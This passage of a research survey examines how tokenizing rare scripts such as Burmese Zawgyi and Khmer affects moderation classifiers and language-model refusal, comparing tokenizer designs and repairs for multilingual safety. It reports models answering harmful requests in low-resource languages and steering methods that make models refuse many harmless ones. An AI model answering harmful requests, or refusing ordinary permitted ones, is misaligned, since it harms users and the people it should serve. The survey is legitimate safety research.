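Both sequences have six code points and 18 bytes, so a tokenizer with only single-byte tokens for Burmese would use 18 tokens for either. But software that reads the Zawgyi version as Unicode gets a mark with no consonant before it, followed by an *n* with an *m* stacked underneath. NFC leaves the sequence unchanged because it cannot detect that the writer meant something else.

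The Unicode Consortium's *Zawgyi_my.txt* contains rules for converting Zawgyi to Unicode. They first replace the code points and then reorder them according to context. Software must detect a text's encoding before applying these rules. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, published in September 2019, describes a statistical model that estimates the encoding from sequences of code points. The company trained the model on public posts whose encoding it already knew. Detection was less accurate for short messages and comments.

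Detection mistakes can also affect other languages. Shan and Mon, two minority languages of Myanmar, use the same range of code points, but Zawgyi doesn't support them. The documentation for Myanmar Tools, the free library on which Facebook based its detector, warns that hand-coded detection rules can mistake Unicode text in these languages for Zawgyi. Converting it would turn correct text into nonsense.

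Facebook wrote that the lack of a single standard for encoding Burmese made it harder to detect banned content automatically and made handling user reports of harmful posts less efficient. In 2018, it stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface language to new users. At about the same time, it started converting all Burmese text to Unicode before passing it to its classifiers for hate speech and other violations. In 2019, it added conversion for readers, so that people with Zawgyi phones could read posts written in Unicode, and vice versa.

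The government was moving to Unicode at the same time. Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate from Zawgyi* (2019) reports that all ministries had switched by April 2019, ahead of a national changeover that autumn. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) still calls Zawgyi the most widely used Burmese font and lists inconsistent encoding as a significant obstacle to processing the language. Saw Aung Myin (2025), who wrote a petition on the subject, said in July that Facebook had switched off automatic conversion for users. Even if that's true, the company may still convert text before its classifiers process it.

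This is good evidence that encoding interfered with moderation, since a company has little reason to invent such a problem. But Facebook didn't publish error rates for the two encodings or for the periods before and after conversion, so nobody can tell from its account how many harmful posts the classifiers missed because of Zawgyi. There was also little Burmese training data, which would have weakened the classifiers in either encoding.

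The same mixture of encodings can enter the training data of language models. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) reports finding both Unicode and Zawgyi text in about 28 million lines of Burmese collected from Common Crawl. The team converted the Zawgyi text before training its translation system. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) reports that some Burmese text online is still in non-Unicode encodings and may end up in raw datasets. If a developer skips the conversion, the model has to learn Burmese in both encodings from an already small amount of text.

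### From accuracy to refusal

The Persian experiment measured answers to quiz questions, and Facebook's account is about classifiers for posts. Neither tested whether a chatbot that refuses a harmful request in one encoding also refuses it in another.

Unless the tokenizer or an earlier program converts two versions of a text to the same form, the model receives different tokens for each. Its safety training will help with both only if the model has learned to connect them, which is less likely for Zawgyi or older Malayalam than for a common variant such as Arabic *yeh* in Persian. If a separate moderation program converts the text but the chatbot doesn't, the two will assess different input.

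How much this affects refusal is uncertain. A model might still refuse harmful requests after encoding changes that lower its accuracy on quiz questions, but where the harm signal is already weak, as in many low-resource languages, even a small loss could matter. A model could also refuse or misread a harmless question because of how the writer's keyboard encoded it.

The comparison suggested for Serbian and Punjabi, which uses the same requests in two scripts, would also work with two encodings. Burmese would be especially useful because a word often has about the same number of bytes in Zawgyi as in Unicode. A tokenizer with few Burmese merges would therefore produce similar token counts for both, so a difference in refusal rates would suggest that the cause is unfamiliar sequences rather than extra tokens. Korean alone couldn't separate the two causes, because its decomposed form is both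 longer and much rarer in ordinary text.

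## What would a different tokenizer change?

A developer can reduce the number of tokens in Khmer text by building a fairer tokenizer before training a model, or by adding Khmer tokens to a finished model. A developer can also drop the vocabulary and let the model read bytes. Researchers have measured how these changes affect token counts and, less often, accuracy. They do not seem to have published measurements of refusal before and after any of these changes.

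Developers who adapt an existing model often keep its tokenizer. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a technical report on models for Southeast Asia, describes further training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models on 150 billion tokens. The team kept the original tokenizer to stay compatible with the models' existing token embeddings. That tokenizer needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the team's previous one. The report concludes that more data "cannot fully compensate for inefficient tokenization". More training can't reduce the number of tokens a sentence takes or the cost of processing them. The token counts don't show whether it can fully compensate for any loss of accuracy or safety.

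### Balancing the tokenizer's training text

The simplest remedy is to put more Khmer into the text used to build the tokenizer. Developers often do this with temperature sampling, which draws text from each language with a probability proportional to

(amount of text in the language)^(1/τ)

A temperature τ of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and higher values make the shares more equal. Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, list how many words FineWeb2, a large web corpus, contains in 11 languages. English has 11.5 trillion, Khmer 0.7 billion and Lao 0.2 billion. Applying the formula to all 11 counts gives these shares:

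| Temperature | English | Thai | Khmer | Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0.20% | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| 1.21 | 89.7% | 0.56% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 3.3 | 43% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Equal shares | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

At a temperature of 3.3, Khmer gets about 400 times its natural share of the tokenizer's training data, so its byte pairs count that much more in selecting merges.

Researchers measure the effect with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Suppose a sentence takes 30 tokens in English, 45 in Thai and 75 in Khmer. The differences between each pair of languages add up to 15 + 30 + 45 = 90. Dividing this by the number of languages times the total number of tokens, 3 × 150 = 450, gives a coefficient of 0.2. If the sentence took the same number of tokens in all three languages, the coefficient would be 0.

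Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary BPE tokenizer on a million sentences in natural proportions, including 604,793 in English, 1,253 in Khmer and 236 in Lao. With a vocabulary of about 90,000, its coefficient was 0.220. In *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 3.3 to balance 30 languages, and ordinary BPE with a vocabulary of 128,000 had a coefficient of 0.064. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of languages differ, but the lower coefficient is consistent with the expected effect of balancing.

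Balancing doesn't remove the gap entirely. When Foroutan and colleagues gave every language the same number of documents, ordinary BPE still produced clearly less equal token counts than their own method. One likely reason is that languages in the Latin alphabet add to each other's pair counts, while Khmer pairs come only from Khmer. A byte-level tokenizer also needs merges just to form single Khmer letters. Arnett and colleagues trained a separate tokenizer for each language, so the languages didn't compete, and equal amounts of text still didn't produce equal token counts.

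### Choosing merges for the worst-served language

Foroutan and colleagues' parity-aware BPE starts each merge by finding the language that needs the most tokens for the same content. It then merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in that language's training text and applies the merge to all languages.

Suppose a developer has only the sentence "I drink water" in English, Hindi and Khmer, and starts from single bytes. The last three columns show the number of tokens after each merge:

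| Merge | Language selected | New token | English | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 13 | 45 | 33 |
| 1 | Hindi | E0 A4 | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| 2 | Hindi | E0 A5 | 13 | 31 | 33 |
| 3 | Khmer | E1 9E | 13 | 31 | 24 |

The fourth merge would go to Hindi again, and English wouldn't get one until it had the longest sentence. Adding a thousand more English sentences to the training text wouldn't change these steps, whereas ordinary BPE would start by merging English pairs.

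The comparison requires a small set of translated sentences, but the larger training text needs only language labels. Once the vocabulary is built, the tokenizer works the same way as any other BPE tokenizer.

The method reduced the Gini coefficient in the 30-language test from 0.064 to 0.007, with almost no change in overall compression. A hybrid version that makes half of its merges in the ordinary way reached 0.015. Another version, for developers without translated sentences, sets a target for each language instead and reached only 0.040.

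Pre-tokenization still limits how short a text can get. With the old letters-only rule, the program could keep selecting Nepali without shortening it. Foroutan and colleagues therefore offer a version that limits how often the program can select the same language within a window of recent merges. This prevents wasted merges but does not remove the inequality between languages.

They also trained models with 3 billion parameters to check whether fairer merges reduce accuracy. Compared with ordinary BPE, the hybrid tokenizer gave slightly higher average scores in 14 of 22 languages and slightly lower ones in 6, but most differences were within the margin of error. Many scores were also close to chance. In Tamil, for instance, the two models scored 31.3% and 32.3%, and chance was 31.3%. The test languages didn't include Khmer, Odia or Amharic, so the results are better evidence that the method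 doesn't reduce accuracy than that it helps rare scripts.

### Reading bytes directly

A model that reads bytes has no merges that could favor some scripts over others. Google's ByT5, published in 2022, applied this idea to T5, an older language model. ByT5 can represent any script, but its input is still UTF-8, which uses three bytes for a Khmer character and one for an unaccented Latin letter.

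A model that reads bytes avoids only the part of the token premium that comes from merges. Petrov and colleagues found that Khmer would still need 3.33 times as many bytes as English, and Burmese 3.51 times as many. Chinese would need slightly fewer bytes than English (0.93 times as many) because its texts have so few characters.

Khmer's premium falls from 8.88 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 3.33 without merges because English gets much longer. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average token of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 covers 4.35 bytes of English, so English text would take over four times as many steps without merges. Khmer would also take more steps, but the increase would be by a smaller factor.

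*MYTE* (Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) changes the byte codes themselves. It gives short codes to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "un" and "ness". The program Morfessor found 4,096 morphemes in each of 99 languages, using word lists from Wikipedia.

MYTE makes room for morpheme codes by reusing the 26 byte values that UTF-8 uses for capital letters. One becomes a capitalization marker, so a capital K is written as the marker followed by a small k. Most of the others begin morpheme codes. MYTE divides scripts into eight groups, and in each group the 64 highest-scoring morphemes get two bytes, the next 4,096 get three, and the rest get four. Khmer shares a group with Thai, Lao, Burmese, Tamil and several others. If ខ្មែរ is among the morphemes, it takes two to four bytes instead of fifteen.

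These are the average lengths of translated sentences in bytes:

| Text | UTF-8 | MYTE |
|---|---|---|
| English | 131 | 109 |
| Low-resource languages, Latin script | 147 | 128 |
| Low-resource languages, other scripts | 305 | 145 |
| Santali in Ol Chiki | 365 | 365 |

MYTE made Burmese sentences almost 70% shorter. Khmer was still among the four longest languages, but the longest of these needed only 1.7 times as many bytes as English, compared with 3.5 times for the longest language in UTF-8. Santali sentences didn't get shorter because MYTE had no morphemes for their script, Ol Chiki. English did get shorter, so Santali went from 2.80 to 3.35 times the length of English. The code table has room to add more scripts.

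Limisiewicz and colleagues trained MyT5, a version of ByT5 that uses these codes. In low-resource languages, it did slightly better than ByT5 at answering questions (75.3 against 73.2) and about equally well at translation and at finding names. It was worse at turning sentences into structured commands (19.6 against 25.1). It also predicted text much better, especially in non-Latin scripts. That last comparison may overstate MyT5's advantage, because the largest retrained ByT5 predicted text worse than the smallest, which suggests that something went wrong in its training.

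### Grouping bytes into patches

Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) shortens the sequence inside the model. A small network combines neighbouring bytes into patches, a large network processes the patches, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. According to Lee and colleagues, BLT can generate text with half the computation needed with Llama 3's tokenizer, without losing accuracy.

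A separate small model sets the patch boundaries. It predicts the next byte, and a new patch starts where the entropy, or uncertainty, of that prediction is high. The entropy is 6 bits when the model gives 64 bytes equal probability, and 0 when it gives one byte all the probability. A model that had learned Khmer well would predict the first two bytes of most letters easily, so it would put few boundaries there. One that had learned mostly English would be uncertain much more often and would cut Khmer into many small patches.

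The amount of training text therefore matters again, even without a vocabulary. Alqahtani and colleagues reject the claim that byte models in general make tokenizer design unnecessary. They argue that reading bytes only moves the problem, because the model has to discover word structure by itself and usually has to process longer sequences.

Later systems differ mainly in whether and how they form patches. According to the overview by Zhang and colleagues, H-Net learns its patch boundaries together with the rest of the model, while EvaByte, which has 6.5 billion parameters, reads every byte separately.

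### Four designs trained on the same text

Lee and colleagues compared ordinary BPE, parity-aware BPE, MYTE and BLT in English and ten other languages of Southeast Asia, including Chinese. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters for each design, all on the same 100 million sentences. "Abugidas" here are Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai:

| | BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | BLT |
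|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token premium, Latin script | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 2.36 |
| Token premium, abugidas | 2.18 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 3.38 |
| Training time (hours) | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| English sentence completion (guessing: 25%) | 54.4% | 53.2% | 44.5% | 44.8% |
| Logical inference (guessing: 33%) | 40.6% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 36.3% |
| Cause and effect (guessing: 50%) | 61.0% | 58.7% | 54.9% | 53.3% |
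| Story endings (guessing: 50%) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 50.6% | 56.5% |
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |

Parity-aware BPE almost eliminated the extra tokens for abugidas, but ordinary BPE scored higher than it in every test shown. MYTE was best at inference and translation. It treats languages fairly evenly but produces long sequences for all of them, turning the training text into 269 billion tokens, compared with 72 billion for ordinary BPE. BLT treated languages the least equally of the four, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its predictor being trained on too little text in non-Latin scripts.

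If fragmentation were the main reason models do badly in these languages, parity-aware BPE should have helped more, but the experiment isn't a strong test of that. Almost 90% of the training sentences were English, and only 28,295 of the 100 million were Khmer. A tokenizer probably can't make much difference to a language the model has hardly seen. The three multilingual multiple-choice tests also don't cover Khmer or Lao.

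The researchers report that the choice of tokenizer had a significant effect on token premiums (p < 0.001) while the type of script didn't (p = 0.090). The comparison covered only nine languages, so the second result doesn't show that script is irrelevant, and script clearly matters under ordinary BPE. They also write that people who use abugidas pay 1.68 times as much as English users under ordinary BPE, but 1.68 is the ratio to the other Latin-script languages, and the ratio to English is 2.18.

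Parity-aware BPE also became slightly less equal across languages with larger vocabularies. As the vocabulary grew from 45,000 to 135,000 tokens, the gap between English and the other languages widened by 36% because English sentences shortened the most. The method helps whichever language is worst off, but it doesn't prevent English from improving more than the others.

### Adding tokens to a finished model

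All of these designs require training a model from scratch. Vocabulary expansion takes less compute because it adds tokens to an existing model and trains it a little further. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. They build a second tokenizer from text in the new language, take its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the model lacks, and add a row for each to the model's tables. They then train part of the model on ordinary text in that language. In seven languages with non-Latin scripts, including Amharic and Burmese, the expanded models generated text two to six times as fast.

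Each new token needs a vector to start from. Mehta and colleagues compared four ways of choosing one:

| Method | Starting vector of a new token |
|---|---|
| Random | random values with the same average and spread as the existing vectors |
| Averaging | the average of the vectors of its old fragments |
| FOCUS | a mixture of existing tokens, weighted by similarity in a separate set of word vectors |
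| Tokens2Words | the model's own activation after combining the fragments, converted to the format of the table |

Averaging the fragments' embeddings loses their order, so two words with the same bytes in a different order would start with the same vector. Averaging is particularly crude for a script that the tokenizer splits into single bytes. Two thirds of the bytes in any Khmer word are E1, 9E or 9F, so the averages of different words are very similar. Tokens2Words avoids this by using the word representations that the model already builds from fragments in its early layers.

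Tokens2Words did best in most languages with non-Latin scripts, by about 20 points in several. Averaging worked best for Latin-script languages, where the fragments are fewer and longer. FOCUS did poorly throughout.

The choice of tokens to add also matters. Adding the most frequent pairs, as BPE does, gave a worse trade-off between token savings and accuracy than adding words the model could already assemble. With more training text, the frequency method saved somewhat more tokens, but accuracy fell by over 60% in some languages.

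Tokens2Words can add only whole words that occur in a text sample, which limits its efficiency gains. Mehta and colleagues' method, FragMend, also adds parts of words that the model assembles while building up a whole word. From just 1,000 training sequences, it found two to three times as many new tokens, and it was up to three times as efficient in languages such as Burmese. Accuracy was no lower than with Tokens2Words in Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian, and only slightly lower in Odia and Burmese.

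Adding very short tokens to the vocabulary did harm because they can break up longer tokens that the original merges would have formed. Leaving out new tokens shorter than three characters raised accuracy on a reading test from 49.0% to 62.5% in Odia and from 55.0% to 68.2% in Gujarati. Chaudhary found with ten published vocabulary expansions that the original pre-tokenizer still limits how far the token count can fall.

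### Turning a finished model into a byte model

Developers can also remove nearly the whole vocabulary from a finished model. Bolmo, a converted version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, groups bytes into patches and needed about 49 billion tokens of further training. In a paper dated November 2026, Zhang and colleagues converted the much larger Qwen3.8-27B without patches. They deleted all merged tokens and kept the vectors for the 256 bytes and a few special symbols, which reduced the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. They didn't change the layers between input and output before training resumed.

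The stripped model could barely read Chinese at first, because the original model had never received 99.4% of Chinese characters as bytes. The researchers trained it on dictionary entries and conversations generated by the original model, and later added Wikipedia articles. Training took 178.6 hours on eight specialized processors.

When the two models answered without first writing out their reasoning, the differences on four of seven tests were too small to detect. The byte model lost 4 to 6 points on a Chinese exam and on following instructions. It improved on tasks that involve individual characters, from 75.2 to 84.0 on one test. It produced Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed and took 6.5 times as long to process a long input.

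Conversion might be easier for a script that the original tokenizer already cuts nearly into bytes. The text would become only slightly longer, and the model would already have learned many of the byte patterns. Zhang and colleagues concentrated on Chinese and English, so they didn't test this.

### What happens to refusal?

None of these token counts or accuracy scores measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Lee and colleagues state that their models had no safety training. The closest evidence comes from Yamaguchi and colleagues, who expanded the vocabularies of finished chat models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and ran three safety tests in the seven target languages.

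Two of the tests measure whether a model assigns a higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. On average, both models improved on these after expansion. The third, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model favors true answers over common misconceptions. Qwen2.5 improved there too, but Llama 3.1 fell by 14 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues prevented this loss with a method called ElChat, which blends the expanded model's weights with those of the original. With ElChat, Llama 3.1 scored 1.4 points higher than before expansion.

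These tests don't measure refusal. A model can assign a low probability to a hateful sentence and still explain how to make a bomb. The expanded models were also trained on more text in each language than the originals, so this comparison doesn't show that the new tokens caused the improvement.

Whole-word tokens might help safety training transfer to rare scripts. If the Khmer word for "bomb" were a single token, the model wouldn't have to assemble it from fifteen or more bytes, and might connect it earlier and more reliably with what it learned from English refusals. Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis. FragMend would be a weak test because it adds only words that the model can already assemble, and fragmentation may not have been the obstacle for those words.

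The opposite concern, also untested, is that safety training may not carry over to tokens added afterward. These tokens never appeared in the harmful requests the model learned to refuse, or in the refusals. The later layers should still respond the same way if a new token produces nearly the same activations as the old fragments did, but they may not if its embedding is poorly initialized or shifts during further training.

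Zhang and colleagues found something similar with ordinary knowledge. After the first stage of training, their byte model couldn't give the Chinese equivalent of any of 12 English terms, though it answered correctly on 11 or 12 of them when working entirely in English. It still had the concepts but had lost their connection to the Chinese words. After further training, it got all 12 right. If a conversion can break the link between a word and its meaning, it could also break the link between a word and the danger it signals, at least for a while.

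Expansion might weaken refusal even if no new token is faulty. Models are often given a chat format in which special tokens follow the user's message, and Llama 3 refused far fewer harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained their models on plain text without the special tokens, which can change how well they work, so ElChat copies their vectors back from the original model. Without that step, Llama 3.1 scored 39% instead of 47% on following English instructions.

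The effect of the new tokens is fairly easy to test in an expanded model, because it keeps its old ones. Researchers could give it the same harmful and harmless Khmer requests twice, once in the new whole-word tokens and once in the old fragments. Further training would have made the old fragments less familiar to the model, so researchers would also need a second model trained on the same Khmer text without new tokens. If the expanded model refused more harmful requests than the second model, but no more harmless ones, the improvement would be due to the new tokens.

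## How far can safety be repaired without changing the tokenizer?

Aziz and colleagues raised the share of harmful Khmer requests that Qwen2.5 refused from 31.1% to 74.3% without retraining the model or changing its tokenizer. Refusals of harmless Khmer requests also rose, from 7.0% to 15.6%. If a small adjustment like this makes a model refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, fragmentation must not have erased the difference between them. If the adjustment fails, fragmentation could be the reason, but so could scarce training data, poor translations or the model's inability to write a refusal in Khmer.

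### Lowering the threshold

Harmful requests in the low-resource languages of the 23-language study still scored higher than harmless ones, but often too low to cause a refusal. Aziz and colleagues therefore added a classifier whose strictness can be adjusted for each language. They trained it on activations from the ten high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. The program adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labels a request harmful, and removes it otherwise.

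They gave the same data to two earlier steering methods. CAST also steers only when a score passes a threshold, while AdaSteer calculates a separate steering strength for each request. These are averages over three models and six languages:

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Classifier, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
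| Classifier, with target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST, with the same examples | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, with the same examples | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST was no more selective than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer made them refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

Four of the six languages have scripts that tokenizers often fragment heavily. The next table gives the difference between the two refusal rates, in percentage points, before and after the repair with target-language examples:

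| Language | Script | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Latin | 13.9 → 46.2 | 85.2 → 93.1 | 37.8 → 52.3 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 3.7 → 38.6 | 36.2 → 64.8 | 11.0 → 23.5 |
| Amharic | Ge'ez | −1.0 → 21.8 | 58.3 → 75.2 | 2.8 → 23.9 |
| Burmese | Burmese | 21.1 → 40.2 | 51.1 → 79.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 24.1 → 58.7 | 68.9 → 82.7 | 39.6 → 53.4 |
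| Sinhala | Sinhala | 29.8 → 49.1 | 61.2 → 82.2 | 36.1 → 56.2 |

The repair's average gain was 19.8 points in the four rare scripts and 21.8 in the two Latin-script languages. If splitting had destroyed the harm signal in rare scripts, the repair should have helped much less there.

The classifier trained only on high-resource languages is even better evidence against the finding by Oppong and colleagues that almost none of the English refusal signal reaches Amharic, because its training included no examples in the target language. It raised the difference for Amharic from −1.0 to 17.1 points in Qwen2.5 and from 58.3 to 71.7 in Gemma 2. In Llama 3.1, however, it did worse than no repair, and the classifier helped only when target-language examples were added to its training.

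Those examples were also added to the classifier's training data, so the threshold may not account for the whole gain. But the examples weren't enough on their own, because a random direction with a threshold set on them classified requests less accurately in all three models. In Gemma 2, examples in one low-resource language helped almost as much in the others, with no stable pattern by script. This transfer was much weaker in Llama 3.1.

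Fragmentation may still have caused part of the original problem. It could lower the scores without erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the classifier would compensate for low scores whatever their cause. A first test would be to compare each language's drop in score with its token count.

### What the repair didn't fix

With Qwen2.5, the classifier had missed 89% of the harmful Burmese requests that the model still answered, compared with 63% in Khmer, 38% in Yoruba, 33% in Sinhala, 29% in Swahili and 23% in Amharic. With Llama 3.1, the share was higher in Swahili (61%) than in Khmer (53%). Heavy splitting could raise the share in Burmese and Khmer by blurring the harm signal, but it would not by itself explain the lower shares in Sinhala and Amharic or the Llama 3.1 results.

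In Amharic, most of Qwen2.5's remaining failures came after the classifier had labeled the request correctly, and some of those failures were probably garbled answers. The garbling could come from having to write each word in many tokens, or from training on too little Amharic. Token count alone doesn't explain why Amharic did worst, because Qwen's vocabulary fragments Burmese far more.

The average also hides large increases in some languages. In Qwen2.5, refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.6% to 25.6% in Sinhala and from 39.8% to 48.6% in Yoruba. These figures may understate the problem in rare scripts. For harmless requests in Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, a second judge put Qwen2.5's refusal rate 14 to 18 percentage points higher than the main judge did, but slightly lower in Swahili. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed after the repair, but most were already close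 to chance, so this is weak evidence that the repair did no damage.

### Giving every request a minimum score

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tried a simpler repair that needs only English examples. Faruna calculated a direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English requests and gave every request a minimum score, α, along it:

new score = the larger of the old score and α

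In the invented language A, a harmful request scored 3.0, a harmless one scored 0.8, and the model refused only requests scoring above 4. Setting α to 5 raises both scores to 5, so the model refuses both. Real refusals depend on more than one score, so the method can be more selective than this example suggests.

These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters at the highest α tested:

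| Language | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

Anchoring worked fairly well in Igala and Igbo, but in Hausa and Swahili the model refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 96 to 100% of harmless requests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in the four West African languages, but Faruna didn't measure its refusals of harmless ones.

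Some of the other figures reported for the smaller Llama can't be right. It refused 30% of harmful Igbo requests before anchoring, so it couldn't have gained the 80 points listed. Faruna also read 128 answers and found that most of the smaller models' supposed refusals only expressed uncertainty about the language. These answers resemble the empty refusals in the Hausa study.

None of the six languages has a heavily fragmented script. Five use Latin letters, and tokenizers generally handle the sixth, Arabic, far better than Khmer or Burmese. Faruna attributes the failure in Arabic to a mismatch between the Arabic and English directions, but measurement may also be a problem. Before any repair, Qwen2.5 refused only 11% of harmful Arabic requests in this test, compared with 82.5% in the test by Aziz and colleagues.

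### Training languages to agree

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, retrained the model instead of steering it. They combined preference training on English answers with a second objective that makes translations of the same request produce activations pointing in the same direction. The method requires translated requests but no answers in the other languages.

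For each request, they take an activation from every translation, scale it to length 1 and make it one column of a matrix. The matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how the columns are spread over different directions. If all columns point the same way, only the largest value, σ₁, is above zero. Leaving out a scaling constant, training minimizes

−log(e^σ₁ ÷ (e^σ₁ + e^σ₂ + …))

With two languages, the result falls as the activations line up:

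| Angle between activations | Singular values | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 53° | 1.26 and 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0° | 1.41 and 0 | 0.22 |

They trained on ten languages and tested on held-out requests from a safety dataset. Some of the shares of safe answers from Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters are these:

| Language | Before training | English preference training only | With consistency training |
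|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 91.1% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |

Qwen2.5's tokenizer needs about five times as many tokens for Bengali as for English. But before training, the model gave a far higher share of safe answers in Bengali than in Swahili, which uses Latin letters, and training raised the Bengali share to 95.0% with the tokenizer unchanged. This much fragmentation evidently doesn't put a fixed limit on safety. The training didn't include Khmer, Burmese or Amharic, so it's unclear whether the result extends to scripts that need even more tokens.

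Success through training also means something different from success through recalibration, because training may teach the model connections between languages that it previously lacked. The result therefore doesn't show that the original model had recognized the harm in the Swahili or Bengali requests.

Bu and colleagues don't report in their main results how many harmless requests the trained models refused. On general-knowledge questions in the training languages, Qwen2.5 fell from 51.2% to 48.5% and Gemma 2 rose from 51.4% to 53.5%, but these scores are weak evidence of how often the models refuse ordinary requests. The unsafe rates before training are also uncertain. The original Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 31% of Deng and colleagues' requests in Swahili, but 94% of its Swahili answers were counted as unsafe in the main results.

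Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, did measure the effect on harmless requests. They replaced the dangerous words in English prompts with labeled gaps such as "illicit substance", translated the resulting templates and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless words. After training models on prompts in 44 languages, they tested them in 60. These are averages across the test languages, with mathematics tested in English:

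| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Apertus, 8 billion | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |

Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it included. However, Olmo 3 also refused many more harmless requests. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Training could also fail in a rare script without the averages showing it.

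*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports gains in languages outside the training set, which included only four of its ten test languages. Its method, like Bu and colleagues', needs no answers in the target languages. The two low-resource languages it singles out, Swahili and Javanese, normally use Latin letters.

### Editing weights and adding filters

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500 search results. Some of the repairs it describes change only small parts of a model. Sparse Weight Editing calculates a correction for the few weights that matter most for safety, and it reduced harmful answers in low-resource languages with little effect on reasoning. Another method copies the layers most important for safety from a well-aligned model into one specialized in a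 particular language. Soteria adjusts only the attention components that contribute to harmful answers in each language.

These repairs can make a model less safe. In one study, training models on another model's refusals raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points until the researchers removed ambiguous examples. In another, teaching a model a new language weakened its safety even though the training text was all harmless. The review also cites evidence that safety training mainly helps languages that are well represented in pretraining, which suggests that scarce data limits repair. Lemofouet and colleagues name fragmented tokenization as a further obstacle for rare scripts but cite no measurement of its effect.

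A separate filter can protect users without changing the chatbot. SEALGuard, a filter trained on about 266,000 prompts in nine languages used in Southeast Asia, blocked harmful prompts 48% more successfully than LlamaGuard. Another approach is to translate text into English before checking it. In a study of toxic language, this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. The classifier then reads English, which takes few tokens, but the translation program must still read the original script with its own tokenizer.
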